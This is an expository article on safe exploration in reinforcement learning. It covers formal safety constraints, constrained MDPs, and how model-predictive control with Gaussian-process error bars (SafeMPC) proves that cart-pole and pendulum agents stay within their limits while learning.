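# Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning: Formal Guarantees and Scalability

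## What safe exploration asks for, and what a safety guarantee can promise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to control a system by acting on it and observing the results. At first the agent has little information about the effects of its actions, so it has to try some whose outcomes it cannot predict, which is called exploration. On a real machine, a bad action may wreck the machine before the agent has learned anything from it. Safe exploration is the problem of letting an agent learn by trial while keeping it out of situations its designers have forbidden, throughout the learning process.

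An agent that does not know which actions do damage seems able to find out only by trying them, unless it is given prior knowledge such as a rough physical model, a region known to be safe, or a cautious controller that already works. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, call such knowledge crucial for anticipating danger without harmful trial and error. They consider the way methods incorporate it a key reason why some give guarantees and others do not.

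### The cart-pole and its vocabulary

The cart-pole, a toy problem from control theory, illustrates the problem. A motor pushes a cart left or right along a straight rail to keep a pole hinged to the cart from falling over. Four numbers fully describe the system at any moment: the cart's position, its velocity, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. These numbers make up the state, and their count, here 4, is the state dimension, the simplest measure of a control problem's size.

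The push is the action. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability to each possible action in that state. The dynamics determine how a state and an action lead to the next state, and the agent usually does not know them. After each step the agent receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. In safe reinforcement learning it also receives a cost, a separate number that measures harm. An episode is one run from a starting state to a reset.

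*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) turns the cart-pole into a safety problem by limiting where the cart and pole can go. The cart starts at position −2 and must reach 2.6 without hitting either end of the rail, at −10 and 3.0. The pole must not touch the floor, which lies 90 degrees to either side of upright. The motor can push with a force of at most 5 in either direction. Because the target is only 0.4 from the end of the rail, a cart that approaches too fast can overshoot and hit the end.

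The obvious cost function here assigns 1 to every step at which the cart is past the end of the rail or the pole is on the floor, and 0 to every other step. *CRAX* (2026), a collection of benchmark tasks for safe reinforcement learning, uses this kind of yes-or-no cost for leaving a permitted region and for exceeding a speed limit. For some hazards, though, its cost grows with how deep the agent has gone in, and for height limits it grows with how far the agent has risen above the threshold. Choosing a cost function therefore includes deciding whether the size of a violation matters.

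In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent collects transitions (state, action and next state), fits a model to them that predicts the next state, and uses the model to work out what a policy would lead to. In model-free reinforcement learning, the algorithm runs the current policy, observes the resulting rewards and costs, and shifts the policy toward whatever did better. The difference matters for safety because a good enough model can show, before the motor applies a push, that the push will send the cart off the rail, whereas a model-free learner has to run a behaviour before it can estimate the danger from the results.

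### Errors that cannot be undone

Textbook exploration rules make no attempt to avoid dangerous situations, as Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) observed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Under epsilon-greedy, the agent usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally a random one. R-max treats every action the agent has not yet explored as if it were excellent. The paper added that more sophisticated strategies, which follow one coherent plan over a long stretch, might do more harm than random actions. It listed safe exploration among five practical research problems in AI safety, alongside side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight and changes between training and use. This listing gave the problem its name and place in that field. A sizable literature on it already existed, and the paper called it arguably the most studied of the five.

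Amodei and colleagues used the running example of a cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They noted that, in practice, engineers often hard-code safeguards against catastrophic actions. For example, a program can override a helicopter's learned policy and make it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them in advance. An agent that runs a power grid could fail in very many ways, and they thought hard-coding a safeguard against each one was unlikely to be feasible.

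Much of the theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming ergodicity, which means that an agent following a suitable policy can eventually get from any state to any other. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out that conventional algorithms depend on this assumption, and that it fails in many applications because an agent cannot recover on its own after a catastrophe. They mention a 2012 algorithm by Moldovan and Abbeel that drops the assumption and instead requires the agent to remain able to return to its initial safe state.

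The agent needs a way back, not just a check that the current state is allowed, because the fatal error can come well before the damage. Cart and pole weigh half a kilogram each and the motor delivers at most 5 newtons, so full braking slows the cart by roughly 5 metres per second every second, treating the pole as dead weight and ignoring friction. If the cart passes its target at 2 metres per second with 0.4 metres of rail left, it can just stop at the end. At 2.5 metres per second, it will go over the end whatever the agent does, even though the cart is still on the rail and the pole is still up when it passes the target.

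Experiments by Koller and colleagues support this. They tested a planning controller that tried to respect the limits over its planning horizon but kept no backup plan for returning to safety. When it looked 5 steps ahead, it crashed in 87.5% of runs, which they attribute to its failure to account for the long-term effects of its actions. With 10 steps the figure fell to 10.4%, but with 15 it rose to 18.7%, apparently because the controller often found no admissible plan and had no backup. Their own method, which at every step keeps a complete plan for returning to a safe region, never crashed. Each figure seems to rest on 48 runs (eight episodes, repeated six times), and zero crashes in 48 runs are compatible with a true crash rate of several percent, so the case for the method rests more on its proof than on this result.

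### Safe while learning, or safe once learned

Much of the work called safe reinforcement learning requires only that the final policy be safe, so the agent may crash many times during training. For example, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, aim for policies that never violate a constraint but explicitly leave safety during training out of scope. They assume that training takes place in a simulator or another setting where accidents are contained.

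This assumption is fair for many robots. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone in simulation, then ran them on the real machines without further training. The simulated humanoid could fail during training without damaging any hardware. Problems arise when the simulator is wrong or does not exist. Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, since no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly. How much safe exploration matters depends largely on whether one agrees with them. A designer who has an excellent simulator and whose machine never has to adapt after delivery can reasonably ignore it.

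The stronger demand is easy to write down. Let $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots, \pi_N$ be the policies an agent uses in successive episodes, let $J_c(\pi)$ be the harm that policy $\pi$ does on average in an episode, and let $d$ be the most that the designers accept. Safety of the learned policy is the single condition $J_c(\pi_N) \le d$. Safety during learning is

$$J_c(\pi_n) \le d \quad \text{for every } n = 1, \dots, N.$$

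Wendl and colleagues contrast this safety condition with performance, which may be poor at first. They try to keep regret, the total shortfall in reward over the episodes, small. With safety, later episodes can't make up for an unsafe early one. The condition applies in full to $\pi_1$, the policy the agent uses when it knows least, so a method that guarantees safety during learning has to start from something that is already safe.

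### Four promises

The literature uses "safe" for at least four different conditions. Here, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of allowed states (cart on the rail, pole off the floor), and $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of allowed actions.

A **hard constraint** holds at every step of every run:

$$s_t \in \mathcal{X} \ \text{ and } \ a_t \in \mathcal{U} \quad \text{for every } t.$$

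Ensuring that a constraint is never violated is often easy for actions, since a designer can limit the motor's output, but it is harder for states. Koller and colleagues remark that, without additional assumptions, it is in general impossible to design a controller that enforces state constraints on a system known only through noisy observations. The exception is a controller that never leaves a region already known to be safe, but it learns almost nothing. When the environment is random, the closest equivalent to never violating a constraint is violating it with probability zero, which is how Wagner and colleagues state their goal.

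A **joint probability constraint** lets the whole run fail with some small probability $\delta$:

$$\Pr\big[\, s_t \in \mathcal{X} \ \text{and}\ a_t \in \mathcal{U} \ \text{for every } t \,\big] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Koller and colleagues call a system with this property $\delta$-safe and set no upper limit on $t$. Mestres and colleagues use a version that covers only the states and ends at a final step $T$.

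A **per-step probability constraint** contains the same symbols in another order:

$$\Pr\big[\, s_t \in \mathcal{X} \ \text{and}\ a_t \in \mathcal{U} \,\big] \ge 1 - \delta \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Here the small risk $\delta$ is incurred again at every step. According to Koller and colleagues, this is typical of model-predictive control (planning a few steps ahead with a model, then replanning) with chance constraints.

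An **expected-cost constraint** limits average harm. It belongs to the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, the framework in which most safe reinforcement learning takes place. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward $r$, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost $c \ge 0$ and a budget $d$, and asks for the policy that solves

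$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. When episodes have a fixed length, it can be set to 1. Because reward and cost are summed separately, a high reward cannot make up for a violation, an advantage that Wendl and colleagues stress.

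*Safe Learning in Robotics*, a 2021 review, sorts safety into three levels: a system satisfies its constraints with certainty, satisfies them with probability $p$, or only has an incentive to satisfy them. At the second level, $p$ may apply to a whole run or to a single step, which are very different guarantees.

### What each promise lets through

If each step independently carries a 0.1% risk of a violation, a run of 1,000 steps stays free of violations with probability $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$, so the chance of at least one violation is 63%. Over the 400 steps (eight episodes of 50) that a cart-pole agent in Koller and colleagues' work spends learning, that chance would be 33%. With any fixed risk per step, however small, an agent that runs for long enough will fail almost surely. The joint constraint rules this out because its $\delta$ bounds the probability of any violation during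 the whole run, whatever its length.

That calculation assumes that steps are independent. If bad steps cluster, the same 0.1% per step lowers the joint probability far less, and if they tend to occur apart, it lowers it more. The expected-cost constraint places even fewer restrictions on how violations are distributed. *Safety Gymnasium*, a set of simulated robot tasks that researchers commonly use to compare algorithms, has a cost limit of 25 per episode, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the benchmark as designed around expected budgets of this kind. If each unsafe step costs 1 and costs are not discounted, an agent can meet the limit by spending 25 steps of every episode in the forbidden region, or by behaving perfectly in 39 episodes and spending all 1,000 steps of the fortieth there.

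Five invented behaviours, each over runs of 1,000 steps, show what the three probabilistic promises register:

| Behaviour | Runs without any violation | Risk at a given step | Expected unsafe steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 unsafe steps in every run, at random moments | 0% | 2.5% | 25 |
| One run in 40 unsafe from start to finish | 97.5% | 2.5% | 25 |
| One unsafe step in every run, at a random moment | 0% | 0.1% | 1 |
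| Independent risk of 0.1% at each step | 37% | 0.1% | 1 |
| One run in 1,000 unsafe from start to finish | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1 |

The last two columns are the same for the first two behaviours, and the same for the other three. Only the joint probability distinguishes the behaviours within each group, and whether it ranks them correctly depends on the machine. If a single violation destroys the machine, 25 scattered unsafe steps are as bad as 1,000, and the second behaviour is much better than the first. If the harm is something like heat in a motor, which dissipates after a brief violation but builds up over a long one, the second behaviour is the dangerous one, even though it scores better on joint probability. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) addresses this sort of case. It criticises expected cost for treating rare severe events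 as equal to frequent mild ones, and proposes measuring how many unsafe steps come in a row.

Even an optimal policy can produce the lopsided pattern. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example with two actions. Going left brings one unit of reward and one of damage, and going right ends the episode. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode has exactly 5 units of damage. If damage may not exceed $c$ on average, the best policy goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ each time, which makes the damage per episode geometrically distributed. For $c = 5$, one episode in six has no damage, and about one in 38 has 20 units or more. Because this policy is optimal for the problem as posed, more training would not remove the spread.

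An intermediate formulation requires the total cost to stay within the budget in every run, not just on average. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists this among the formulations for agents that must be safe with probability one even during training, and notes that it is stricter than the usual limit on expected cost. The agent with 25 unsafe steps in every episode would satisfy this constraint, but the one with the disastrous fortieth episode would not.

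Discounting leaves another gap in the guarantee, because it gives little weight to late costs. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost at step 500 is multiplied by less than 0.01. If each unsafe step costs 1, a policy that is safe for the first 138 steps and unsafe at every step after that has a discounted cost of just under 25.

### Getting from one promise to another

The promises do form a ladder. A hard constraint implies the joint one, which implies the per-step one with the same $\delta$, which in turn limits the expected number of unsafe steps to $\delta$ times the length of the run. Nothing guarantees the way back up for free, though one can pay for it. Wachi and colleagues give the inequality that does this, which goes back to Boole:

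$$\Pr[\text{at least one unsafe step}] \ \le\ \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

With a cost of 1 per unsafe step and no discount, a budget of $d = 0.01$ therefore ensures that at least 99% of runs are entirely safe. A budget of 25 gives no useful bound on the probability of a violation, because the bound is 25 and a probability is never above 1. The budget can also be stricter than necessary. If runs last 1,000 steps, an agent that is unsafe at every step of one run in 1,000 keeps 99.9% of runs safe but exceeds the budget of 0.01 a hundredfold. More generally, Mestres and colleagues note that a suitable cost can imply the joint constraint, but the two formulations are not equivalent. In their view, specifications in robotics are often naturally joint.

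When the budget $d$ is zero, a constraint on average cost is also a hard constraint, because a nonnegative cost with an average of zero is zero with probability one. Wagner and colleagues use this to pursue a hard constraint with algorithms built for CMDPs. The weakness of the usual formulation is therefore its positive budget. They consider a positive budget appropriate for things like battery charge or wear, but not where a violation means catastrophe, since no amount of catastrophe is acceptable.

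Another shortcut constrains the probability of being safe at a step, averaged over all steps of the run. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) uses this constraint because the average has the same form as a sum of rewards, so ordinary learning algorithms can maximise it. The paper acknowledges that a high average is necessary but not sufficient for joint safety, and adds a safety margin to make it sufficient up to a chosen time horizon. The third behaviour in the table shows why a margin is needed, because its average is 99.9% but none of its runs is safe.

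Probabilistic safety guarantees differ in where the randomness comes from. Koller and colleagues assume a cart that obeys deterministic physics, so the $\delta$ in their guarantee is the probability that the learner's statistical model is wrong about those physics by more than its error bars allow. This probability covers every step that matters in the run, so the risk does not grow with the number of steps. If the error bars fail, the guarantee no longer applies at all. For Mestres and colleagues, the randomness lies in the start of the episode, the policy and the environment, so the agent faces the risk anew in each episode.

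The guarantee also depends on what "the whole run" includes. If a joint constraint with $\delta$ = 1% applies to each episode separately, it still allows an expected ten unsafe episodes in a training run of 1,000, even if every policy satisfies it. In this sense, safety throughout learning means that every policy is acceptable, though accidents may well occur. Mestres and colleagues prove a guarantee of this type, in which the policies exceed the constraint by at most a bounded amount over $K$ updates, with a probability that falls in proportion to $K$. The definition of Koller and colleagues does not let accidents accumulate across episodes in this way, because it treats everything from the first step of learning onward as a single run with no end.

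### Strong promises and large systems

The kind of safety guarantee is related to when it takes effect. In the table of algorithms that Wachi and colleagues compiled, DOPE, by Bura and colleagues, is the only one of the many online methods for expected cumulative cost with a safety guarantee during training. Of the eight methods for a constraint that must hold at every step with probability one, seven have such a guarantee. The table is a selection and dates from 2024, so the exact proportions matter less than the difference between the two groups. Even DOPE is, according to Wendl and colleagues, a method for small-scale tabular problems, whose states fit into a finite list.

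Stronger guarantees require more prior knowledge. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where one violation is catastrophic, such as a collision or exceeding a voltage limit in a power system, and warns that they need accurate models and a tolerance for overcautious behaviour. A cart-pole can be modelled accurately with a page of mechanics. A humanoid is much harder to model, and Mestres and colleagues trained theirs without a model. They also give a theorem, but state that the implementation used in their experiments does not meet some of the theorem's assumptions.

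Wendl and colleagues generalise from such cases that methods with theoretical guarantees often struggle to scale to complex tasks, while methods that scale typically fail to ensure safety during learning. In its strongest form, the claim is that strong guarantees and large systems exclude each other. This can be read as a summary of results so far, which a single good experiment could overturn. It can also be read as a claim about the problem itself, that the knowledge a proof requires grows faster with the state dimension than anyone can supply it. The evidence so far supports at most the first reading. Establishing the second would require showing which premise of the proofs fails as dimensions are added, and that no weaker premise would suffice.

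## How model-predictive control proves that constraints will hold

Many proofs that an agent will stay within its constraints while it learns come from model-predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller measures the current state, uses a model to plan a short sequence of actions, applies the first action, and plans again from the new state. The proofs depend on the conditions that a plan must meet before the controller may act on it.

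### The planning problem

Suppose for now that the controller has a perfect model $f$, so that $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. At time $t$ it solves

$$\max_{a_{0|t},\,\dots,\,a_{T-1|t}} \ \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} r(s_{k|t}, a_{k|t})$$

subject to

$$
\begin{aligned}
s_{0|t} &= s_t, \\
s_{k+1|t} &= f(s_{k|t}, a_{k|t}) && \text{for } k = 0, \dots, T-1, \\
s_{k|t} &\in \mathcal{X}, \quad a_{k|t} \in \mathcal{U} && \text{for } k = 0, \dots, T-1, \\
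s_{T|t} &\in \mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The subscript $k|t$ marks a prediction that the controller makes at time $t$ for $k$ steps later. The horizon, $T$, is the number of steps in the plan. The first two conditions make the plan start from the present state and follow the model, and the third keeps it within the limits on states and actions. The last condition makes the plan end in the terminal set $\mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}}$, a region where the designers already know how to keep the system safe. A plan that meets all the conditions is feasible.

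The safety proof depends only on the constraints in the optimisation problem, so designers can choose any objective. The same proof covers a controller that maximises reward and one that collects informative data.

Some MPC controllers have no terminal set. *Cautious Bayesian MPC* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2020) uses such a formulation and considers it good enough for many applications. It also cites an industrial problem with 256 state variables and 32 inputs that existing solvers can handle, so the optimisation alone need not be what has kept the proofs to small systems. Without a terminal set, the horizon should ideally be as long as the task, so that nothing happens after the plan ends, but for long tasks it usually has to be shorter. A plan without a terminal condition may then respect every limit for $T$ steps and leave the cart at full speed just before the end of the rail.

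### Why one safe plan leads to another

A set of allowed states $\mathcal{C} \subseteq \mathcal{X}$ is control-invariant if, from every state in it, some allowed action leads to another state in it:

$$\text{for every } s \in \mathcal{C} \text{ there is an } a \in \mathcal{U} \text{ with } f(s, a) \in \mathcal{C}.$$

A system that enters such a set can stay in it forever. A backup policy $\pi_{\text{b}}$ is a controller that, in each state of the set, picks an action that keeps the system there.

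For the cart from the previous section, again with the pole as dead weight and no friction, the states in which the cart stands still on the rail form a control-invariant set. The backup policy is to leave the motor off. Much larger control-invariant sets also include states in which the cart is moving but can stop in time. If it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, a cart at position $x$ moving right at velocity $v$ can do so whenever $x + v^2/10 \le 3$. Finding the largest control-invariant set is hard for a complicated machine, but the proof works with any such set, and planning partly compensates for using a smaller one. A controller whose terminal set contains only standstill states can still enter any state from which it can stop within its horizon.

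An MPC problem has recursive feasibility if a feasible plan at one step guarantees that a feasible plan exists at the next. The standard proof constructs the next plan from the old one. Suppose that at time $t$ the controller has a feasible plan $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_{T-1}$, which leads through the states $s_1, s_2, \dots$ to a final state $s_T$ in the terminal set. It applies $a_0$ and, because the model is perfect, arrives at $s_1$. Now consider the sequence

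$$a_1,\ a_2,\ \dots,\ a_{T-1},\ \pi_{\text{b}}(s_T).$$

All but the last of these actions come from the old plan, so they take the system through states that the controller has already checked, ending at $s_T$. The last action comes from the backup policy and keeps the system in the terminal set. The shifted plan is therefore feasible, though the controller may find a better one. If the system starts in the terminal set, $T$ steps of the backup policy serve as the first plan, and by induction every later step has a feasible plan too.

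Suppose the motor gets a new command every 0.1 seconds, full braking slows the cart by 0.5 metres per second each step, and $T = 4$. The cart is at 2.6 and moves right at 1.5 metres per second. It can coast for one step and brake for three, which brings it to rest at 2.975, just short of the end of the rail at 3.0. After the first step it is at 2.75. Coasting for a second step before braking would bring it to rest at 3.125, so the controller has to reject that plan. But it can still brake for three steps, as in the old plan, and then leave the motor off for one.

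The horizon also limits how aggressively the controller can act. A cart that starts from rest and must always be able to stop within $T$ steps never goes faster than $0.5\,(T-1)$ metres per second, because its next action uses up one of the steps. Its top speed is 1.5 metres per second when $T = 4$, and it never moves when $T = 1$.

Wabersich and Zeilinger use an easier way to ensure that the planning problem always has a solution. They let predicted states exceed the limits, but subtract a penalty from the reward for any excess. In convex problems, a large enough penalty gives the same plan as hard limits would whenever those limits can be met. Wabersich and Zeilinger also tighten the limits on states slightly to leave a margin for model errors. At the start of each episode, their learner draws a model at random from those that the data leave plausible, and plans as if that model were true.

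This guarantee is weaker than recursive feasibility with hard limits. If a controller with the true model would respect the tightened limits in expectation, then the expected share of unsafe episodes goes to zero as the number of episodes grows. The agent may well still have accidents early on, when it has the least data.

### When part of the dynamics is unknown

The induction relies on the system arriving exactly where the plan predicted. A learner's model is wrong to some extent, so the real system ends up somewhere else, and the rest of the old plan may no longer be safe from there. Koller and colleagues repair the argument in a method they call SafeMPC. They split the dynamics into two parts,

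$$s_{t+1} = h(s_t, a_t) + g(s_t, a_t),$$

where $h$ is a model that the designers supply, for example from textbook mechanics with inaccurate masses, and $g$ is the error of that model, which the agent has to learn. The real system is deterministic, but the agent's measurements of it are noisy.

To learn $g$, they use a Gaussian process (GP), a statistical model that gives each prediction together with an error bar. It rests on a kernel $k(z, z')$, a function that expresses how closely the values of $g$ at two inputs should resemble each other. An input $z$ here is a state together with an action. After $n$ observations with noise of standard deviation $\lambda$, the GP predicts a value $\mu_n(z)$ with a standard deviation $\sigma_n(z)$ given by

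$$\sigma_n^2(z) = k(z,z) - k_n(z)^{\mathsf T}\,(K_n + \lambda^2 I)^{-1}\, k_n(z).$$

The vector $k_n(z)$ contains the kernel values between $z$ and the inputs observed so far, and the matrix $K_n$ contains the kernel values between pairs of observed inputs. Data close to $z$ make the second term large and the error bar small. Suppose there is a single observation, $\lambda = 0.1$, and the kernel is $e^{-d^2/2}$ for inputs at distance $d$. The standard deviation is then 0.10 at the observed input, 0.80 at distance 1, and nearly 1 at distance 3. Without any data, it would be 1 everywhere.

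The proof requires a calibrated model, one whose error bars contain the truth. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the inequality

$$|\mu_{n,j}(z) - g_j(z)| \le \beta\, \sigma_{n,j}(z)$$

must hold for every component $j$ of the state, at every input that the planner uses, at every time step. The factor $\beta$ determines how many standard deviations the error bars span. For functions $g$ that are regular enough, Koller and colleagues take a suitable value from earlier work,

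$$\beta_n = B_g + 4\lambda \sqrt{\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

$B_g$ is an upper bound on the complexity of $g$, measured relative to the kernel, and $\gamma_n$ is the most information that $n$ observations could yield about $g$. The designers must supply $B_g$ in advance. The next section examines the drawbacks of this and other assumptions.

### Enclosing every possible next state

Error bars at a single input are enough to plan one step ahead. For a second step, the controller needs to predict from a whole set of states, because it doesn't know exactly where the first step will lead. The true set of possible states quickly takes on a shape too complicated to compute with, so Koller and colleagues enclose it in an ellipsoid, the set of states $s$ with

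$$(s - c)^{\mathsf T} Q^{-1} (s - c) \le 1.$$

The vector $c$ is the centre of the ellipsoid, and the matrix $Q$ determines its size and shape.

The first ellipsoid is a single point, the current state. To get from one ellipsoid to the next, the method replaces $h$ with its linear approximation around the centre. A linear map turns an ellipsoid into another ellipsoid, here with centre $h(c,a) + \mu(c,a)$ and shape $A Q A^{\mathsf T}$, where $A$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h$ with respect to the state. The method then adds a margin for everything that this approximation leaves out. In component $j$ the margin is

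$$d_j = \beta\,\sigma_j(c,a) + \tfrac{1}{2} L_{\nabla h, j}\, l^2 + L_g\, l,$$

where $l$ is the largest distance from the centre to the edge. The first term is the GP's error bar at the centre, the second covers the curvature of $h$, and the third covers how much $g$ can change between the centre and the edge. The constants $L$ are Lipschitz constants, which are upper limits on how fast a function can change.

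The margins form a box, which the method encloses in an ellipsoid, stretching each side by a factor of the square root of the state dimension. It then adds this ellipsoid to the one from the linear map and encloses the sum in another ellipsoid. These approximations can only enlarge the set. So if the real state lies in one ellipsoid and the error bars are right, the next real state lies in the next ellipsoid, and so on for every later step of the plan.

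Koller and colleagues give a variant that also linearises the GP's prediction. It can produce smaller ellipsoids and needs Lipschitz constants only for functions the designers can compute, not for the unknown $g$.

The drawback of such chains is that the ellipsoids can grow quickly. Take a system with a single state variable and the prior model $h(s, a) = 1.2\,s + a$. Suppose that $L_g$ is 0.1 and that the error bar $\beta\sigma$ is 0.05 everywhere. In one dimension an ellipsoid is an interval, and its half-width $r$ follows

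$$r_{k+1} = (1.2 + 0.1)\, r_k + 0.05.$$

It starts at zero and reaches 0.45 after five steps and 2.13 after ten. The plan is a fixed list of actions, so it doesn't account for corrections the controller could make along the way.

SafeMPC therefore plans with feedback rules. At each step the action is $a + K(s - c)$, a planned push plus a correction proportional to the real state's distance from the centre. In the example, $K = -0.7$ reduces the factor 1.2 to 0.5. The term for $g$ rises from 0.1 to 0.12 because the action now varies with the state. The half-width then follows $r_{k+1} = 0.62\, r_k + 0.05$, which levels off at about 0.13. The drawback is that the controller must reserve some of its force for the corrections. Koller and colleagues fix $K$ beforehand and optimise only the planned pushes, because optimising both seemed hard to do reliably.

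It remains to check whether each ellipsoid lies within the limits. Any limit of the form $H s \le b$, with a row of coefficients $H$, cuts off the states on one side of a flat boundary. An ellipsoid stays on the right side of it exactly when

$$H c + \sqrt{H Q H^{\mathsf T}} \le b.$$

For the right end of the cart's rail, the predicted position plus the ellipsoid's half-width in that direction must not exceed 3.0. The actions the feedback rule could produce also form an ellipsoid, with shape $K Q K^{\mathsf T}$, and must pass the same kind of test against the motor's limits.

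### The theorem of SafeMPC and its proof

The full planning problem of SafeMPC looks like the one for a perfect model, with ellipsoids in place of predicted states. Every ellipsoid must lie within $\mathcal{X}$, every action the feedback rules could produce must lie within $\mathcal{U}$, and the last ellipsoid must lie within the terminal set.

The controller always has a stored plan, which at first consists of $T$ repetitions of the backup policy. At each step it tries to solve the planning problem. If it succeeds, the new plan replaces the stored one. If it fails, it removes the rule it applied at the previous step from the front of the stored plan and appends the backup policy to the end. Either way, it then applies the first rule of the stored plan, observes the next state and updates the GP.

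The theorem states that if the system starts in the terminal set, the backup policy works as assumed and the model is calibrated, then the system is $\delta$-safe, meaning that the probability of any violation during the whole run is at most $\delta$.

The guarantee is probabilistic only because the error bars may be wrong. If every error bar the planner uses is correct, the controller has a safe way to continue at every step. At the start, the backup policy is safe by assumption. After that, the controller follows either a new plan or an old one. If the plan is new, the real system stays inside the plan's ellipsoids, which lie within the limits and end in the terminal set. The same holds if the plan is old, because its ellipsoids contained every state that the real system could reach under the plan's rules, and the real system has not changed. When the old plan runs out, the system is in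 the terminal set and the backup policy takes over.

The 2019 theorem requires less of the backup policy than the standard argument does. An earlier version, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018), required the terminal set to be invariant under the backup policy, so that the system would never leave the set again. The 2019 theorem lets the system leave the terminal set, provided that it stays within $\mathcal{X}$ while the backup policy is in use.

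The theorem does not establish recursive feasibility for the planning problem. Koller and colleagues explain that, after shifting the plan by one step, they cannot guarantee that any feedback rule will keep the next ellipsoid inside the terminal set. The problem is nonlinear and non-convex, and the terminal set need not be invariant, although many robust MPC proofs require it to be. New data also change the GP's predictions, so the controller's new ellipsoids may not fit inside the old ones, and a plan that passed the test at one step may fail it at the next.

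The stored plan makes up for this. It was safe for the real system when the controller found it, whatever a later model predicts, so the controller can keep following it. The stored plan also covers cases in which the numerical solver misses a feasible plan, which can easily happen in a non-convex problem. The proof assumes that the controller knows its true state when it plans, and that noise affects only the data for the GP. Koller and colleagues suggest handling an uncertain state by starting from an ellipsoid instead of a point.

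### What SafeMPC achieved in experiments

Koller and colleagues first used SafeMPC to explore the dynamics of a simulated pendulum that has to stay upright. Its state has two dimensions, the angle and the angular velocity. The prior model omitted friction and used too low a mass, and the GP started from 25 observations that the backup policy had collected in the safe region. The experiment set no explicit limits on the state. Requiring every plan to end in the terminal set was enough to keep the pendulum from falling.

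One experiment allowed the pendulum to be put into any state before each of 300 measurements. Each measurement used the state and action with the largest error bar among those from which the controller had a verified way back. Progress was measured by how much information the data gave about $g$. With a horizon of 1, this information levelled off early because the controller could go only one step outside the safe region. A horizon of 4 gave the best exploration. With a horizon of 5, the controller was too cautious because the ellipsoid at the end of the plan was often too large to fit into the terminal set. When the pendulum ran for 200 steps without resets, a horizon of 4 was again best and 5 was slightly worse.

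As with the cart that must be able to stop, a longer horizon gives access to more states, but it also gives the uncertainty more steps in which to grow. Collecting data shrinks the error bars, which makes long horizons more useful. They yielded little information at first but later overtook short ones, so Koller and colleagues suggest adapting the horizon during learning.

In the cart-pole experiment, the agent also had a task to perform. Guaranteeing a return to safety requires planning only a few steps ahead, but judging how an action will affect task performance may require planning much further ahead. The agent therefore made two plans at once, both starting with the same action. One was the chain of ellipsoids back to safety, with a horizon of 2. The other was a longer plan that estimated task performance and ignored the safety limits. The agent thus chose the best action that still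 had a verified way back, whereas a separate safety check would only have corrected an action after the learner had chosen it.

The previous section gave crash rates for a controller without a backup plan. That controller, cautious MPC, is the baseline here. It kept only the longer plan and added approximate probability constraints to it. Each cost below is the sum of the cart's squared distances from its goal, so lower is better. The costs come from the last of the eight episodes and exclude episodes in which the agent crashed.

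| Steps in the longer plan | Cautious MPC, episodes failed | Cautious MPC, cost | SafeMPC, episodes failed | SafeMPC, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 281.88 | 0% | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 164.26 | 0% | 661.04 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 153.16 | 0% | 163.42 |

With 15 steps, SafeMPC was safe, and its cost was only 7% higher than that of the baseline's successful episodes. With 5 steps, it was also safe, but its cost of over 1,000 suggests that the cart made hardly any progress towards its goal. A cart that never left its starting point would score about 1,080 if the reported figures omit the factor of 0.1 in the paper's cost formula. They seem to omit it, because with the factor a motionless cart would score about 108, better than any entry in the table.

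Longer safety horizons did not clearly help here. Performance improved fairly steadily across episodes with horizons of 1 or 2, but fluctuated more with 3 or 4. Koller and colleagues suspect that the longer horizons allowed more aggressive manoeuvres, which made the controller fall back on the stored plan more often. Without the longer plan for the task, the agent found no reasonable strategy at any safety horizon.

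These experiments did not satisfy all the conditions of the theorem. Koller and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2 because the theoretical value can be too conservative. Two standard deviations cover about 95% of cases for a single normally distributed prediction, which is far weaker than a guarantee for all inputs and steps together. They also derived the backup policy from the equations of the true system, which a real learner would not have. The absence of crashes is therefore evidence that the design works in simulation under these relaxed conditions.

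### Proving that the agent also learns

SafeMPC's theorem guarantees safety but not learning, so a controller that never found a feasible plan and ran the backup policy forever would still satisfy it. In *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent can stay safe and also learn the dynamics well enough in a limited time, in one continuous run without resets. They describe this combination as the first of its kind. The new part is the guarantee of learning, since SafeMPC could already stay safe without resets.

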